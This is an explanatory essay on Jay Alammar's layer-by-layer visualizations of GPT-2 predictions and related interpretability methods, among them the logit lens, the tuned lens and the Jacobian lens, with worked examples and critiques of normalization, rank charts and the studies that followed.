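# Jay Alammar's "Finding the Words to Say": reading a language model's prediction layer by layer

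## The post and its method: turning a middle layer into a ranking of words

"Finding the Words to Say: Hidden State Visualizations for Language Models" is an illustrated article that Jay Alammar published in January 2021. It examines how the prediction of the next word takes shape inside GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers and converts the output of the last layer into a score for every word it can write. Alammar applied the same conversion to the output of every layer, which gives each layer its own ranking of candidate words. The article charts how words rise and fall in the rankings from one layer to the next.

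Alammar writes visual explanations of machine learning. The best known is "The Illustrated Transformer" (2018), about the network design that GPT-2 uses. On Practical AI's *Episode #212*, Alammar also mentioned write-ups of GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. "Finding the Words to Say" (2021) is the second part of a series. The first part, "Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models" (2020), covered input saliency (how much each word of a prompt contributed to the output) and the activity of neurons inside the layers.

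Both parts use Ecco, an open-source Python library that Alammar wrote to make such figures. It runs in Jupyter notebooks, which show code alongside its output. Ecco loads pretrained models and, according to its documentation, is not meant for training or fine-tuning. An early repository page described it as an alpha release of a research project, not ready for production.

### From text to a prediction

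GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

The vectors then go through the model's layers. The largest model OpenAI released has 48 layers, and the smallest has 12. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions into the vector at the current position, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Alammar numbers the layers from 0, so "after layer 0" means after the first layer.

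The vector at position 5 starts as a representation of token 5, but the model is trained to predict token 6 from the vector's final version. Alammar's charts are meant to show how the vector changes from one to the other across the layers.

The conversion into words comes at the end. After a rescaling step called final layer normalization, the model multiplies the hidden state by the output head, a matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary (the code calls it lm_head). The product is a list of 50,257 raw scores, or logits. A token's logit is high when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as that token's row. The softmax formula then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

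*p*(v) = exp(*z*(v)) / Σ exp(*z*(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

A decoding rule picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest logit, while sampling draws at random from several high-scoring ones. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its output head and for the table that supplies the first vectors. This is easy to miss in Hugging Face's widely used version of the code, which gives the two separate names. Because this matrix links vectors to words at both the bottom and the top of the stack, it is natural to try using it to translate the vectors in between into words.

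### Reading a layer before the last

Alammar's method keeps the output head and changes what goes into it. For one position in the text and one layer *l*, the steps are these:

1. Run the model on the text and keep *h*ₗ, the hidden state after layer *l*.
2. Compute the logits *z*ₗ = *W* *h*ₗ.
3. Apply softmax, if the chart is to display probabilities.
4. Sort the tokens. The rank of a token is 1 plus the number of tokens with a higher logit, so rank 1 is the top candidate and rank 50,257 the last.

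Softmax preserves the order of the tokens, so it doesn't affect their ranks. The source code in Ecco's *Output*, the documentation page for the charts, uses softmax for the chart that prints probabilities and sorts the raw logits for the two that print only ranks. Because of the shift by one position, the code reads the hidden states at position 5 to chart the token at position 6. Anyone who repeats the exercise by hand also has to allow for an offset in the layer numbering. In Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook that applies the output head to a layer of the reader's choice, a model with 12 layers returns 13 sets of hidden states, because the first set holds the vectors that enter the stack.

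The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented model small enough to work out on paper. Its vocabulary has three tokens, each hidden state has two numbers, and the model has no normalization step. The rows of *W* are (1, 1) for "red", (2, 0) for "blue" and (−1, 1) for "the".

| | Vector | Logit of "red" | Logit of "blue" | Logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state after one layer | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
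| What the next layer adds | (2, −1) | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Hidden state after the next layer | (3, 1) | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| The same state, rotated by 90 degrees | (−1, 3) | 2 | −2 | 4 |

After the first of these layers, "red" has rank 1 and a probability of 0.67. The next layer adds a vector that favours "blue", which moves to rank 1 with a probability of 0.88. A chart of ranks would show the two words swapping ranks, and a reader would reasonably attribute the change to the second layer.

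Training does not ensure that the output head will work on middle layers. It scores only the last layer's output, so the hidden states in the middle could in principle take any form that later layers can use. Nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (August 2020), which introduced the technique under the name "logit lens", describes a hypothetical model for which it would fail. The model performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and then works in the rotated coordinates. No information is lost and the final predictions are identical, but the output head fits only the last set of coordinates and would return nonsense at any earlier layer. The bottom row of the table shows an example, where the hidden state from the row above has been rotated and "the" now ranks first.

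GPT-2 mostly escapes this problem because of how its layers connect. Each one adds to its input and does not replace it:

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *f*(*h*ₗ),

where *f* is the part that the layer learned. A layer that has nothing to contribute at some position can leave the vector almost as it was, and a direction that stands for a word after layer 20 will tend to stand for it after layer 21. Because multiplication by *W* is linear, the logits change by exactly *W* *f*(*h*ₗ), as the second row of the table illustrates.

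Nostalgebraist's second reason concerns training. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of a network's weights, penalises one large change more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. For example, if a single change of size 10 adds 100 to the penalty, ten changes of size 1 add only 10 in total. Training should therefore tend to produce models that turn input into output in small steps, which a layer-by-layer chart needs. Nostalgebraist offered this as a plausible explanation, not a demonstration, and was puzzled that it did not fit the first layer, where the change is abrupt.

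Later work has shown that the additive design does not by itself make the middle layers readable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other model families whose layers also add to their input. The paper attributes this to "representational drift", in which a feature may have one direction at one layer and a somewhat different one at a later layer. This is a mild form of the rotating model. Alammar's choice of GPT-2 was fortunate in this respect, and a reader who uses the same charts on another model cannot assume that the middle rows mean anything.

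### Three charts

Alammar's first chart lists the top ten tokens for a single position after each layer, with their probabilities. It can reveal candidates that nobody would have thought to look for, but a token that falls below tenth place disappears from it.

The second chart covers a whole stretch of generated text. Each column is a token in that text, each row is a layer, and each cell shows the token's rank at that layer. A reader can follow one word from a rank in the tens of thousands up to the top, and can compare it with neighbouring words to see which reached their final rank in earlier or later layers. The chart doesn't show which tokens ranked higher, such as the 39 ahead of a token with rank 40.

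For the third chart, the reader chooses the words, and Ecco plots their ranks at each layer for one blank in one sentence. Alammar uses it for the kind of test that linguists set, comparing a singular and a plural verb. The chart can show which verb ranks higher at a layer, but both may be far from the top, so the higher-ranked verb is not necessarily a likely output there.

All three require a model that predicts the next token. Ecco raises an error for masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides.

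### What Alammar took from the logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted the logit lens on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In the main experiment, nostalgebraist fed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper to the 48-layer GPT-2 and plotted the results for a short part of the abstract in three ways. The first plot showed the top token at each layer, coloured by its logit. The second showed how the final layer's top token ranked at each layer. The third showed the distance between each layer's probabilities *q* and the final probabilities *p*, measured by the KL divergence, Σ *p*(v) log(*p*(v)/*q*(v)), which is zero when the two agree and grows as *q* gives less weight to the tokens that *p* favours.

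In these plots, nostalgebraist saw predictions move from nonsense in some very early layers, through shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, to better guesses. Some stages are sometimes missing. After "an aut", for instance, a middle layer ranked "oreceptor" first, which makes a real English word but the wrong one, and later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". Later layers do not always reach the correct word. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final choice was a comma, but the paper's actual next word was "billion". In most cases, the model's final choice already ranked high by the middle of the stack. Because nostalgebraist made these observations by eye on a few passages and did not count how often the pattern holds, they are best taken as a description of what such charts tend to look like.

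More strangely, hidden states almost never translated back into the token the model had just read. After the first layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. Readers objected that KL divergence is not a true distance, since its value depends on the direction of the comparison, and nostalgebraist ran the comparison again from the input's side. The jump away from the input was still there but far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

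A word can rank poorly in a middle layer even when the model has the information it needs to produce it. One example prompt ended with "Other times, when people say", after a sentence about people sometimes using "plasma" to mean a state of matter. The repetition makes the next word obvious, and the model predicted it correctly, but "plasma" ranked poorly until the very last layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the word remained unusually visible from layer to layer, and the later position seems to have picked it up only near the end. A poor rank therefore means only that the vector at that position in that layer does not yet point toward the word. Nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" with this limitation in mind, and warned that the hidden states probably contain other information that no list of scores over tokens can reveal.

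Alammar adopted the projection and the rank plot from nostalgebraist, whom he credited. Alammar (2021) gave more specific credit in *Ecco*, the paper that presented the library at a computational linguistics conference in August 2021. He described how nostalgebraist had projected hidden states into the vocabulary with the output head, and added that Ecco can create such plots. A later description of Ecco calls the chart a logit lens visualization. Nostalgebraist may not have been the first to use the technique. A comment under the logit lens post points to a paper on BERT from a few months earlier that used essentially the same one.

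Alammar's additions were practical. Nostalgebraist had shared a notebook, while Alammar's library, Ecco, produces each chart with a single command. The article dropped the KL divergence and relied on ranks, which readers can understand without mathematics. Alammar also added a comparison of words chosen in advance, which nostalgebraist's plots don't include. This brings the method closer to a test, because the reader can fix the right and wrong answers before running the model.

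Nostalgebraist and Alammar both show grids of ranks, but they track different tokens. Nostalgebraist follows the token that the model ranks first after the last layer, so the last row is all 1s by construction, whatever token comes next in the text. Alammar follows the token that the model actually wrote. The two are the same under greedy decoding but can differ under sampling, where the random draw may select a token ranked 8th or 30th after the last layer. A final rank other than 1 in one of Alammar's charts therefore results from sampling and doesn't indicate an error in the last layer.

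### The credit to Voita, Sennrich and Titov

Alammar's article names a second source for the method, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a 2019 paper by Elena Voita, Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov. That credit is misleading, because they never passed a middle layer through an output head. They studied a closely related question, how the representation of a token changes from layer to layer.

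They trained the same six-layer network for three tasks: translation, predicting the next word, and filling in masked words. They then estimated how much information a hidden state carries about the token just read and about the token to be predicted. They collected hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between cluster and token. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the network that predicted the next word, information about the token just read fell from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token rose.

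For the rest of the analysis they used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that scores the similarity of two sets of vectors between 0 and 1. They also counted how often a hidden state's nearest neighbours shared some property with it, such as the same preceding word. Alammar described the work correctly in the Ecco paper, under canonical correlation analysis, and named only nostalgebraist in connection with the projection onto the vocabulary.

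The older paper, by Voita and colleagues, independently supports Alammar's charts, because its finding that a prediction builds up through the layers does not assume that the layers share coordinates. Canonical correlation gives a perfect score to any two sets of vectors that are linear transformations of each other, including rotations. Rotation also preserves clusters, since it leaves the distances between points unchanged. The paper's measurements would therefore be the same in nostalgebraist's imaginary model with rotating layers, where the logit lens would return gibberish. Unlike Alammar's charts, they do not show which word is ahead after a given layer. They also come from small networks trained on sentences from a translation dataset, so they make the same gradual build-up likely in GPT-2, but it was not measured there.

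## The repeated number: what a rank and a probability mean at a middle layer

Alammar's first example is a prompt with an obvious continuation. DistilGPT2, a six-layer model that Hugging Face trained to imitate the smallest GPT-2, continues the text " 1, 1, 1," with " 1" (the space is part of the token). The token " 1" ranks 31st after layer 0, 7th after layer 1, 5th after layer 2, and 1st from layer 3 onward.

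The probabilities come from the same hidden states as the ranks but give a different impression. After layer 1, " 1" already ranks seventh among 50,257 tokens, but its probability is only 0.03%. Its probability later reaches 100%, then drops to about 59% after the last layer, where " 2" has 18%. The ranks alone suggest a steady climb that ends at layer 3. The probabilities look more like a sudden jump followed by a late drop, which the ranks don't show because " 1" stays in first place.

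The timing of the climb fits an observation in *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist gave the 48-layer GPT-2 a text that repeated the same passage exactly, many times. The repetition showed up in the predictions of the upper half of the layers but not the lower half, even after several rounds. In DistilGPT2, " 1" reaches first place after the fourth of six layers, although it already ranks fairly high before that.

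Alammar took the late drop to mean that the last layer adds some caution to the prediction. A model could well learn to do this. The training penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives nearly all its probability to " 1" therefore gets a large penalty whenever a list goes on to " 2". But the way Ecco makes the chart allows for another explanation.

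### What happens between layer 4 and the last row

The explanation lies in final layer normalization, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write as

LN(*h*) = γ ⊙ (*h* − *m*) / *s* + *b*.

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the hidden state *h*, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The model learned the gain vector γ and the bias vector *b* in training. The step centres the hidden state, brings it to a standard size, scales each coordinate by γ, and adds the same vector *b* every time.

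Ecco's *Language Model*, the documentation page for the class that runs the model, shows that Ecco takes the list of hidden states returned by Hugging Face's library, drops the first entry (the vectors that enter the stack), and stores the rest with the output head. An early release of Hugging Face's GPT-2 code saves the hidden state before each layer, then applies the final layer normalization after the last layer and saves the result. For DistilGPT2, Ecco therefore stores the raw states after layers 0 to 4 and the normalized state after layer 5. The functions behind all three of Ecco's charts pass each of these states directly to the output head.

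The last row of a chart therefore correctly shows the model's real output, but the earlier rows leave out the normalization that the model applies before its output head. The change from layer 4 to layer 5 also reflects both layer 5's computation and the normalization. Because the documented code is newer than Alammar's article, it is strong evidence, but not proof, that the article's charts were made this way.

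Dividing by *s* can change the probabilities drastically on its own. The odds of one token over another are exp(*z*₁ − *z*₂), where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are their logits, so multiplying every logit by *c* raises the odds to the power *c*. In Alammar's last row, the odds of " 1" over " 2" are 59 to 18, or about 3.3 to 1. The table shows how these odds would change if all the logits were scaled up.

| Logits multiplied by | Odds of " 1" over " 2" | Share of " 1" between the two |
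|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 378 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 143,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

No token changes rank in any of these cases. GPT-2's hidden states tend to be large in the late layers, so leaving out the division can inflate the logits there and push the top token toward 100%. Some or all of the fall to 59% may come from the normalization that first appears in the last row.

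A short experiment would distinguish the two explanations by applying final layer normalization and then the output head to the state after layer 4, and reading off the probability of " 1". A result near 59% would mean that layer 5 did not lower the probability, while a result near 100% would support Alammar's reading. This test would follow Alammar's later advice to treat visualizations as a starting point for testable and falsifiable hypotheses. Some late revision by the layers themselves would not be surprising, since Nostalgebraist normalized the state at every layer and still saw the top token's logit rise steadily and then shift in the last few layers.

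### Why the ranks can change too

Dividing all logits by the same number leaves the ranks alone, but the other parts of the normalization can change them. If *w*(v) is the output head's row for token v, the token's logit after normalization is

*z*(v) = *w*(v) · (γ ⊙ (*h* − *m*)) / *s* + *w*(v) · *b*.

Centring subtracts a different amount from each token's logit, because the rows of the output head differ. The gain changes how much each coordinate counts. The last term, *w*(v) · *b*, raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the text. Even *s* can affect the ranks, because a larger *s* shrinks every term except this one.

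Another invented model, with four numbers in each hidden state, shows the steps one at a time. The rows of its output head are (1, 0, 1, 0) for "red", (1, 0, 0, −1) for "blue" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "the".

| Step | Vector | Logit of "red" | Logit of "blue" | Logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden state | (5, 5, 1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Subtract the mean, 3 | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Divide by the standard deviation, 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
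| Multiply by the gain (4, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Add the bias (0, 5, 0, 0) | (4, 6, −1, −1) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Every step except the division changes the ranking. "Red" ranks first in the raw state, "blue" after centring, and "the" after the bias is added. A chart made without normalization would put "red" first at this layer, and one made with it would put "the" first, although both start from the same hidden state.

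We would have to measure how often this happens in GPT-2, but there is reason to expect it sometimes, because hidden states in models of this kind often contain a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest. Those coordinates can dominate the logits in a raw projection, but a learned gain can shrink them before they reach the output head.

Nostalgebraist's plots fall between the two treatments because they use the hidden state after centring and division but before the gain and bias. Later papers usually define the logit lens with the full final layer normalization. Three "logit lens" charts of one model can therefore give three different ranks for the same token at the same layer.

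The bias *b* is the easiest part to interpret. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the four sizes of GPT-2 on 5,000 sequences of web text, with and without *b*, and compared the average predictions with how often each word occurs in the training text. Without *b*, common words lost probability and rare words gained it. In the smallest model, the fixed amount that *b* adds to a word's score, *w*(v) · *b*, followed word frequency closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order. Removing *b* raised the KL divergence between the average prediction and the word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest model, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the largest.

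Removing *b* also harmed the smallest model's predictions much more than the largest model's. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, from 19.4 to 65.9 in the smallest model and from 11.4 to 12.1 in the largest. The experiment did not include DistilGPT2, but that model was trained to imitate the smallest one, so it probably depends heavily on *b* too.

In Ecco's charts, this bonus for common words appears only in the last row, so a common word can jump ahead there because of the bonus rather than the last layer's computation. In the repeated-number example, " 1" already ranked first, so the bonus did not change the top token. It may still have changed the margin, because it multiplies the odds of " 1" over " 2" by a fixed factor, exp((*w*(" 1") − *w*(" 2")) · *b*).

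### Learned corrections: the tuned lens

Adding the normalization would not remove representational drift between layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) proposes a correction for this drift. It starts from the fact that the logit lens in effect sets the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. If those layers add something similar on nearly every text, the model can come to rely on that addition, and zero is then a poor substitute for it.

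The tuned lens adds a learned vector *c* in place of the zero, together with a learned change of coordinates *A*:

TunedLens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* LN(*A*ₗ *h*ₗ + *c*ₗ)).

Each layer has its own *A* and *c*. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained these corrections to bring each layer's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

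Belrose and colleagues also found a problem with the plain logit lens beyond its failures on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the top token was often the one the model had just read. Someone charting those models would mostly see the input rather than a developing prediction. But they judged that the logit lens "works reasonably well" for GPT-2, though the tuned lens still had lower perplexity across the models they compared.

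They also found that the logit lens was systematically skewed. Averaged over many texts, it gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did and others less. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits, even though one model was about 75 times the size of the other.

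This skew matters when we describe a layer as "updating" a prediction. You can't know in advance which way a rational update will go on average, because if you could, you would already have made it. If a lens regularly puts too much weight on some tokens in the middle layers, their later decline is predictable and may only reflect the lens's error shrinking. The drop from 100% to 59% may have the same cause. If Ecco showed the top token near 100% just before the last layer on most prompts, regardless of content, the drop would not be evidence that the model lowers a number's probability because it is repeated.

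The tuned lens has its own weakness. Because it is trained to match the final answer, *A* and *c* can pick up any clue in an early hidden state that correlates with that answer, including clues the model has not yet used. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors in models, relays an objection from the creators of a newer method that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, without showing that step. On " 1, 1, 1," a tuned lens might rank " 1" first at a very early layer even if the model had not settled on it there.

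### The Jacobian lens and a test on GPT-2

The newer method is the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic published a shorter account, *A global workspace in language models*, in July 2026. The lens is built from causal effects within the model, and nothing is trained to match the final answer. A small change to the hidden state after layer *l* passes through the remaining layers and changes the final hidden state at the same position and at later ones. A table of these effects, called a Jacobian matrix, records how much each number in the final state changes for a small change in each number of the earlier state.

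Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix *J*ₗ per layer. The lens is then

JacobianLens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* LN(*J*ₗ *h*ₗ)).

If *J*ₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. If the remaining layers rotate the coordinates, *J*ₗ includes that rotation. Because the average includes effects on later positions, a high score for a word means that the hidden state tends to make the model produce that word now or later in the text. Alammar's charts, by contrast, are about which token comes next.

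Gurnee and colleagues report that their lens finds meaningful content in earlier layers where the logit lens produces nothing readable, but they describe its output as noisy in roughly the first third of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, puts the lens's most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In later layers, the output reduces to the model's upcoming answer.

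In September 2026, a self-described beginner posted a comparison on LessWrong of the two lenses in GPT-2 small and medium. The comparison used 60 prompts that were not used to build the Jacobian lens, and recorded the rank each lens gave the model's final top token at each layer. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens had median ranks in the thousands at early layers. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two differed by one rank at the remaining layer.

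The first version of the test built the Jacobian lens from only 30 sequences, far fewer than Anthropic used. Increasing the number to 150 made little difference, and the median rank at the ninth layer was still 405. Leaving out the first positions of each text helped a great deal at early layers, but the Jacobian lens still did not outperform the logit lens at any of them. The implementation passed a basic check: it gave exactly the logit lens's output when *J* was set to the identity.

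The comparison favours the logit lens, because the Jacobian lens is not mainly meant for finding the next token. The test therefore also included the tokens up to five positions further ahead, using one layer of GPT-2 small, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. These results are weak evidence about large models, where Anthropic developed the method. They suggest that in the small GPT-2 models, a plain output head with normalization is a better tool for Alammar's question than the more elaborate Jacobian lens.

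### Common words and early ranks

The same test shows that a good rank can come from a constant preference for common words instead of a prediction. Both lenses add the fixed bonus *w*(v) · *b* at every layer, and in this test the bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of word frequency. Subtracting it moved the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers, but much of its apparent success after the first layer had come from this preference. Since the next token in ordinary text is often a common word, a lens that favors common words will rank many correct answers fairly high without using the prompt.

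The problem was clearer in another variation, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in *J*. This version of the Jacobian lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it put only nine different tokens in first place across all 60 prompts, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces.

The change from 43 to 910 does not apply directly to Ecco's charts. If Ecco leaves out final layer normalization in the earlier rows, those rows contain no bonus to subtract, so the bonus cannot explain why " 1" ranks 31 after layer 0. That rank could still be uninformative, because raw hidden states may favour certain tokens on almost any text for other reasons, such as a few oversized coordinates. A simple control would be to chart " 1" at the same layer for commas in lists that contain no repeated number. If " 1" ranks near 31 there too, its rank after layer 0 is not evidence that the model has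 detected the repetition.

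## The list of European Union countries: which words settle early and which late

The largest chart in Alammar's article tracks how a model continues a numbered list of European Union countries. Alammar gave GPT2-Large, a 36-layer version of GPT-2, the start of the list, with Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria. The continuation needs four kinds of token in turn: a country name, a newline, the next number and a full stop.

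The rows run from layer 0 to layer 35, and each cell's colour shows the token's rank at that layer. The column for a token that settles early is almost all one colour, while the column for one that settles late changes colour near the last row.

Newlines and full stops rank at the top from layer 0. The list numbers settle around layer 9, about a quarter of the way through the stack. Country names emerge only in the last five layers.

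This order roughly matches how much each prediction requires. A list number is almost enough to predict the full stop after it, although common tokens can also rank high early for reasons unrelated to the prompt. To predict the next number, the model has to find the previous number earlier in the text and add one. A country name depends on the subject of the list, which countries belong to the Union and which names the list already contains, and several answers are still acceptable. The chart suggests this explanation but does not test it.

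As with "plasma" in nostalgebraist's example, a late rise in rank doesn't rule out earlier processing. GPT2-Large could have determined much earlier that a country comes next, or even which one. Ecco also apparently leaves out the final layer normalization in every row but the last, so a chart that applied it to every row might show the names rising sooner.

### How Chile got onto the list

One country the model wrote was Chile, which is not in the European Union. After the final layer, " Chile" ranked 43rd, while every other country the model wrote ranked in the top three. Alammar attributed the error more to the sampling than to the model.

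The usual way to sample from GPT-2 is to keep only the *k* tokens with the highest logits, apply softmax to them so their probabilities sum to one, and draw one at random with those probabilities.

Alammar gives the sampling cutoff *k* as 50 for a GPT2-XL version of the chart. If GPT2-Large ran with the same setting, " Chile" was still eligible for sampling at rank 43, though a cutoff of 40 would have excluded it. When the user gives no decoding settings, Ecco uses those in the model's configuration, so users can get sampled text without asking for it.

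A low-ranked token is unlikely to be drawn at any one step, but the chance of drawing one at some point grows with the length of the list. If the tokens ranked 4 to 50 together hold 5% of the probability each time a country name is due, the chance of drawing at least one of them over ten names is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, changing the decoding strategy does not change a model's trained parameters. With greedy decoding, the same GPT2-Large would not have produced "Chile" at that point, and in this sense Alammar's diagnosis is right. The diagnosis does not establish how good the model's ranking was.

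Rank 43 is poor for a country on this list, but it is still in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary. Chile is a country whose name begins with C, the next letter in a list that has so far been alphabetical. Ecco's chart for comparing chosen words could help test whether the letter matters. If " Chile" ranked far above " Peru" at the same position, alphabetical order would be a likely reason.

At most 25 of the 42 tokens ahead of " Chile" could have been correct new entries, because the Union had 28 members when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and three were already in the prompt. At least 17 of the tokens must have been something else, such as other countries, alternative spellings or pieces of words.

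The chart also leaves out the probability. With 42 tokens at least as likely, " Chile" had a probability of at most 1/43, or 2.3%, but it could have been far lower. This error would turn up regularly in repeated runs if the probability were 2%, but almost never if it were 0.001%. Training penalises a model for giving probability to wrong continuations, so probability on a wrong country counts as the model's error even when the country appears only because of a random draw.

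### From one list to thousands of sentences

In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) looked for the same kind of pattern in 2,500 sentences from news, scientific text, short stories, tweets and code. Rathi mainly used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and compared it with the smallest GPT-2. Rathi applied the final layer normalization at every layer and tracked the rank of the token that came next in the sentence, whereas Alammar's chart tracks the tokens the model generated.

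Rathi counted a token as settled at the first layer where its rank did not change for five layers in a row, and assigned the last layer's number to any token that never met this test. The averages for Qwen3-0.6B were as follows.

| Part of speech | Mean settling layer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 22 | 950 |
| Determiner | 25 | 2,246 |
| Preposition | 25 | 3,437 |
| Auxiliary verb | 27 | 1,433 |
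| Noun | 27 | 6,361 |
| Verb | 27 | 3,673 |
| Proper noun | 28 | 4,438 |

Function words, which carry grammar more than meaning, settle in earlier layers than content words such as nouns and verbs. Rathi reports a gap of 5.9 layers between conjunctions and proper nouns, and found a similar order in all four kinds of natural-language text. Proper nouns settle last, as the country names do in Alammar's chart.

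But these numbers are hard to interpret because of how settling is defined. The last layer that can begin a run of five is layer 24, so proper nouns could average 27.9 only if almost none of them had such a run. A token that reaches rank 1 can easily stay there for five layers, while one around rank 3,000 will nearly always move a little. The averages therefore largely reflect how often the model predicts each kind of word correctly. Verbs failed to reach rank 1 at any layer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 32.6% for determiners.

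Rathi also excluded tokens that settled before layer 10 from the averages, because the logit lens is unreliable in those layers. This removes tokens like Alammar's newlines and may make the gap between easy and hard words look smaller than it is.

Rathi also studied tokens that climb sharply only in the last quarter of the layers. The model's final prediction was wrong for 86.1% of them, even when Rathi accepted synonyms and other close matches. Rathi doesn't report the same error rate for the other tokens, but does report that 27.8% of the late climbers reached rank 1 at some layer, compared with 47.4% of the tokens that rose smoothly and early. Rathi argues that the final probability cannot detect this kind of failure, but it averaged 3.5% for the late climbers and 16.6% for the early ones.

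Rathi used how each token's rank rises through the layers to calculate an uncertainty score. This score separated right from wrong predictions somewhat better than the final probability did (0.815 versus 0.778, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But calculating it requires knowing the correct token, so in this form it could not have warned a user about Chile.

### Early guesses and later revisions

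Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on timing in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, because they track the token that the model ranks first after the last layer. This avoids confusing a word that the model fails to predict with one that settles late. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer.

When the final prediction was a determiner, it first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. Punctuation also reached it early, which agrees with the full stops in Alammar's chart.

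Gupta and colleagues also tested factual answers that the models got right. In Pythia-6.9B, single-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15. In three-token answers, the first token did so around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written the start of a name, the rest is easier to predict. In a list of countries, "Czech" should therefore settle later than the "Republic" that follows it, so the claim that country names settle late is probably most accurate for the first token of a name.

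They call the overall process "guess-then-refine". After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early guesses.

The early guesses depend heavily on the choice of lens. With the plain logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that most top-ranked tokens in early layers were rare rather than common. They attribute this to the logit lens failing at those layers. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final probabilities. When an early hidden state contains little useful information, the best match is close to the average prediction, which favours common words, so the common-word guesses could come from the lens rather than the model.

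One of their replies is that such a bias would appear at every layer, while the frequent tokens dominate only the early ones. This is not convincing, because a lens can rely less on averages once the hidden state contains more information. In a stronger test, they trained a new lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers, which makes a simple training bias less likely, at least for that word.

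Another experiment used the model's answers, rather than a lens, to infer what it was doing. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, and replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from a task where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one. They interpret this to mean that the model first gathers the valid options and then chooses among them. If GPT2-Large treats the countries in the same way, the names of several members should rise together before one takes the lead, and a chart that tracks only the chosen name would miss the first stage.

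### Order without training

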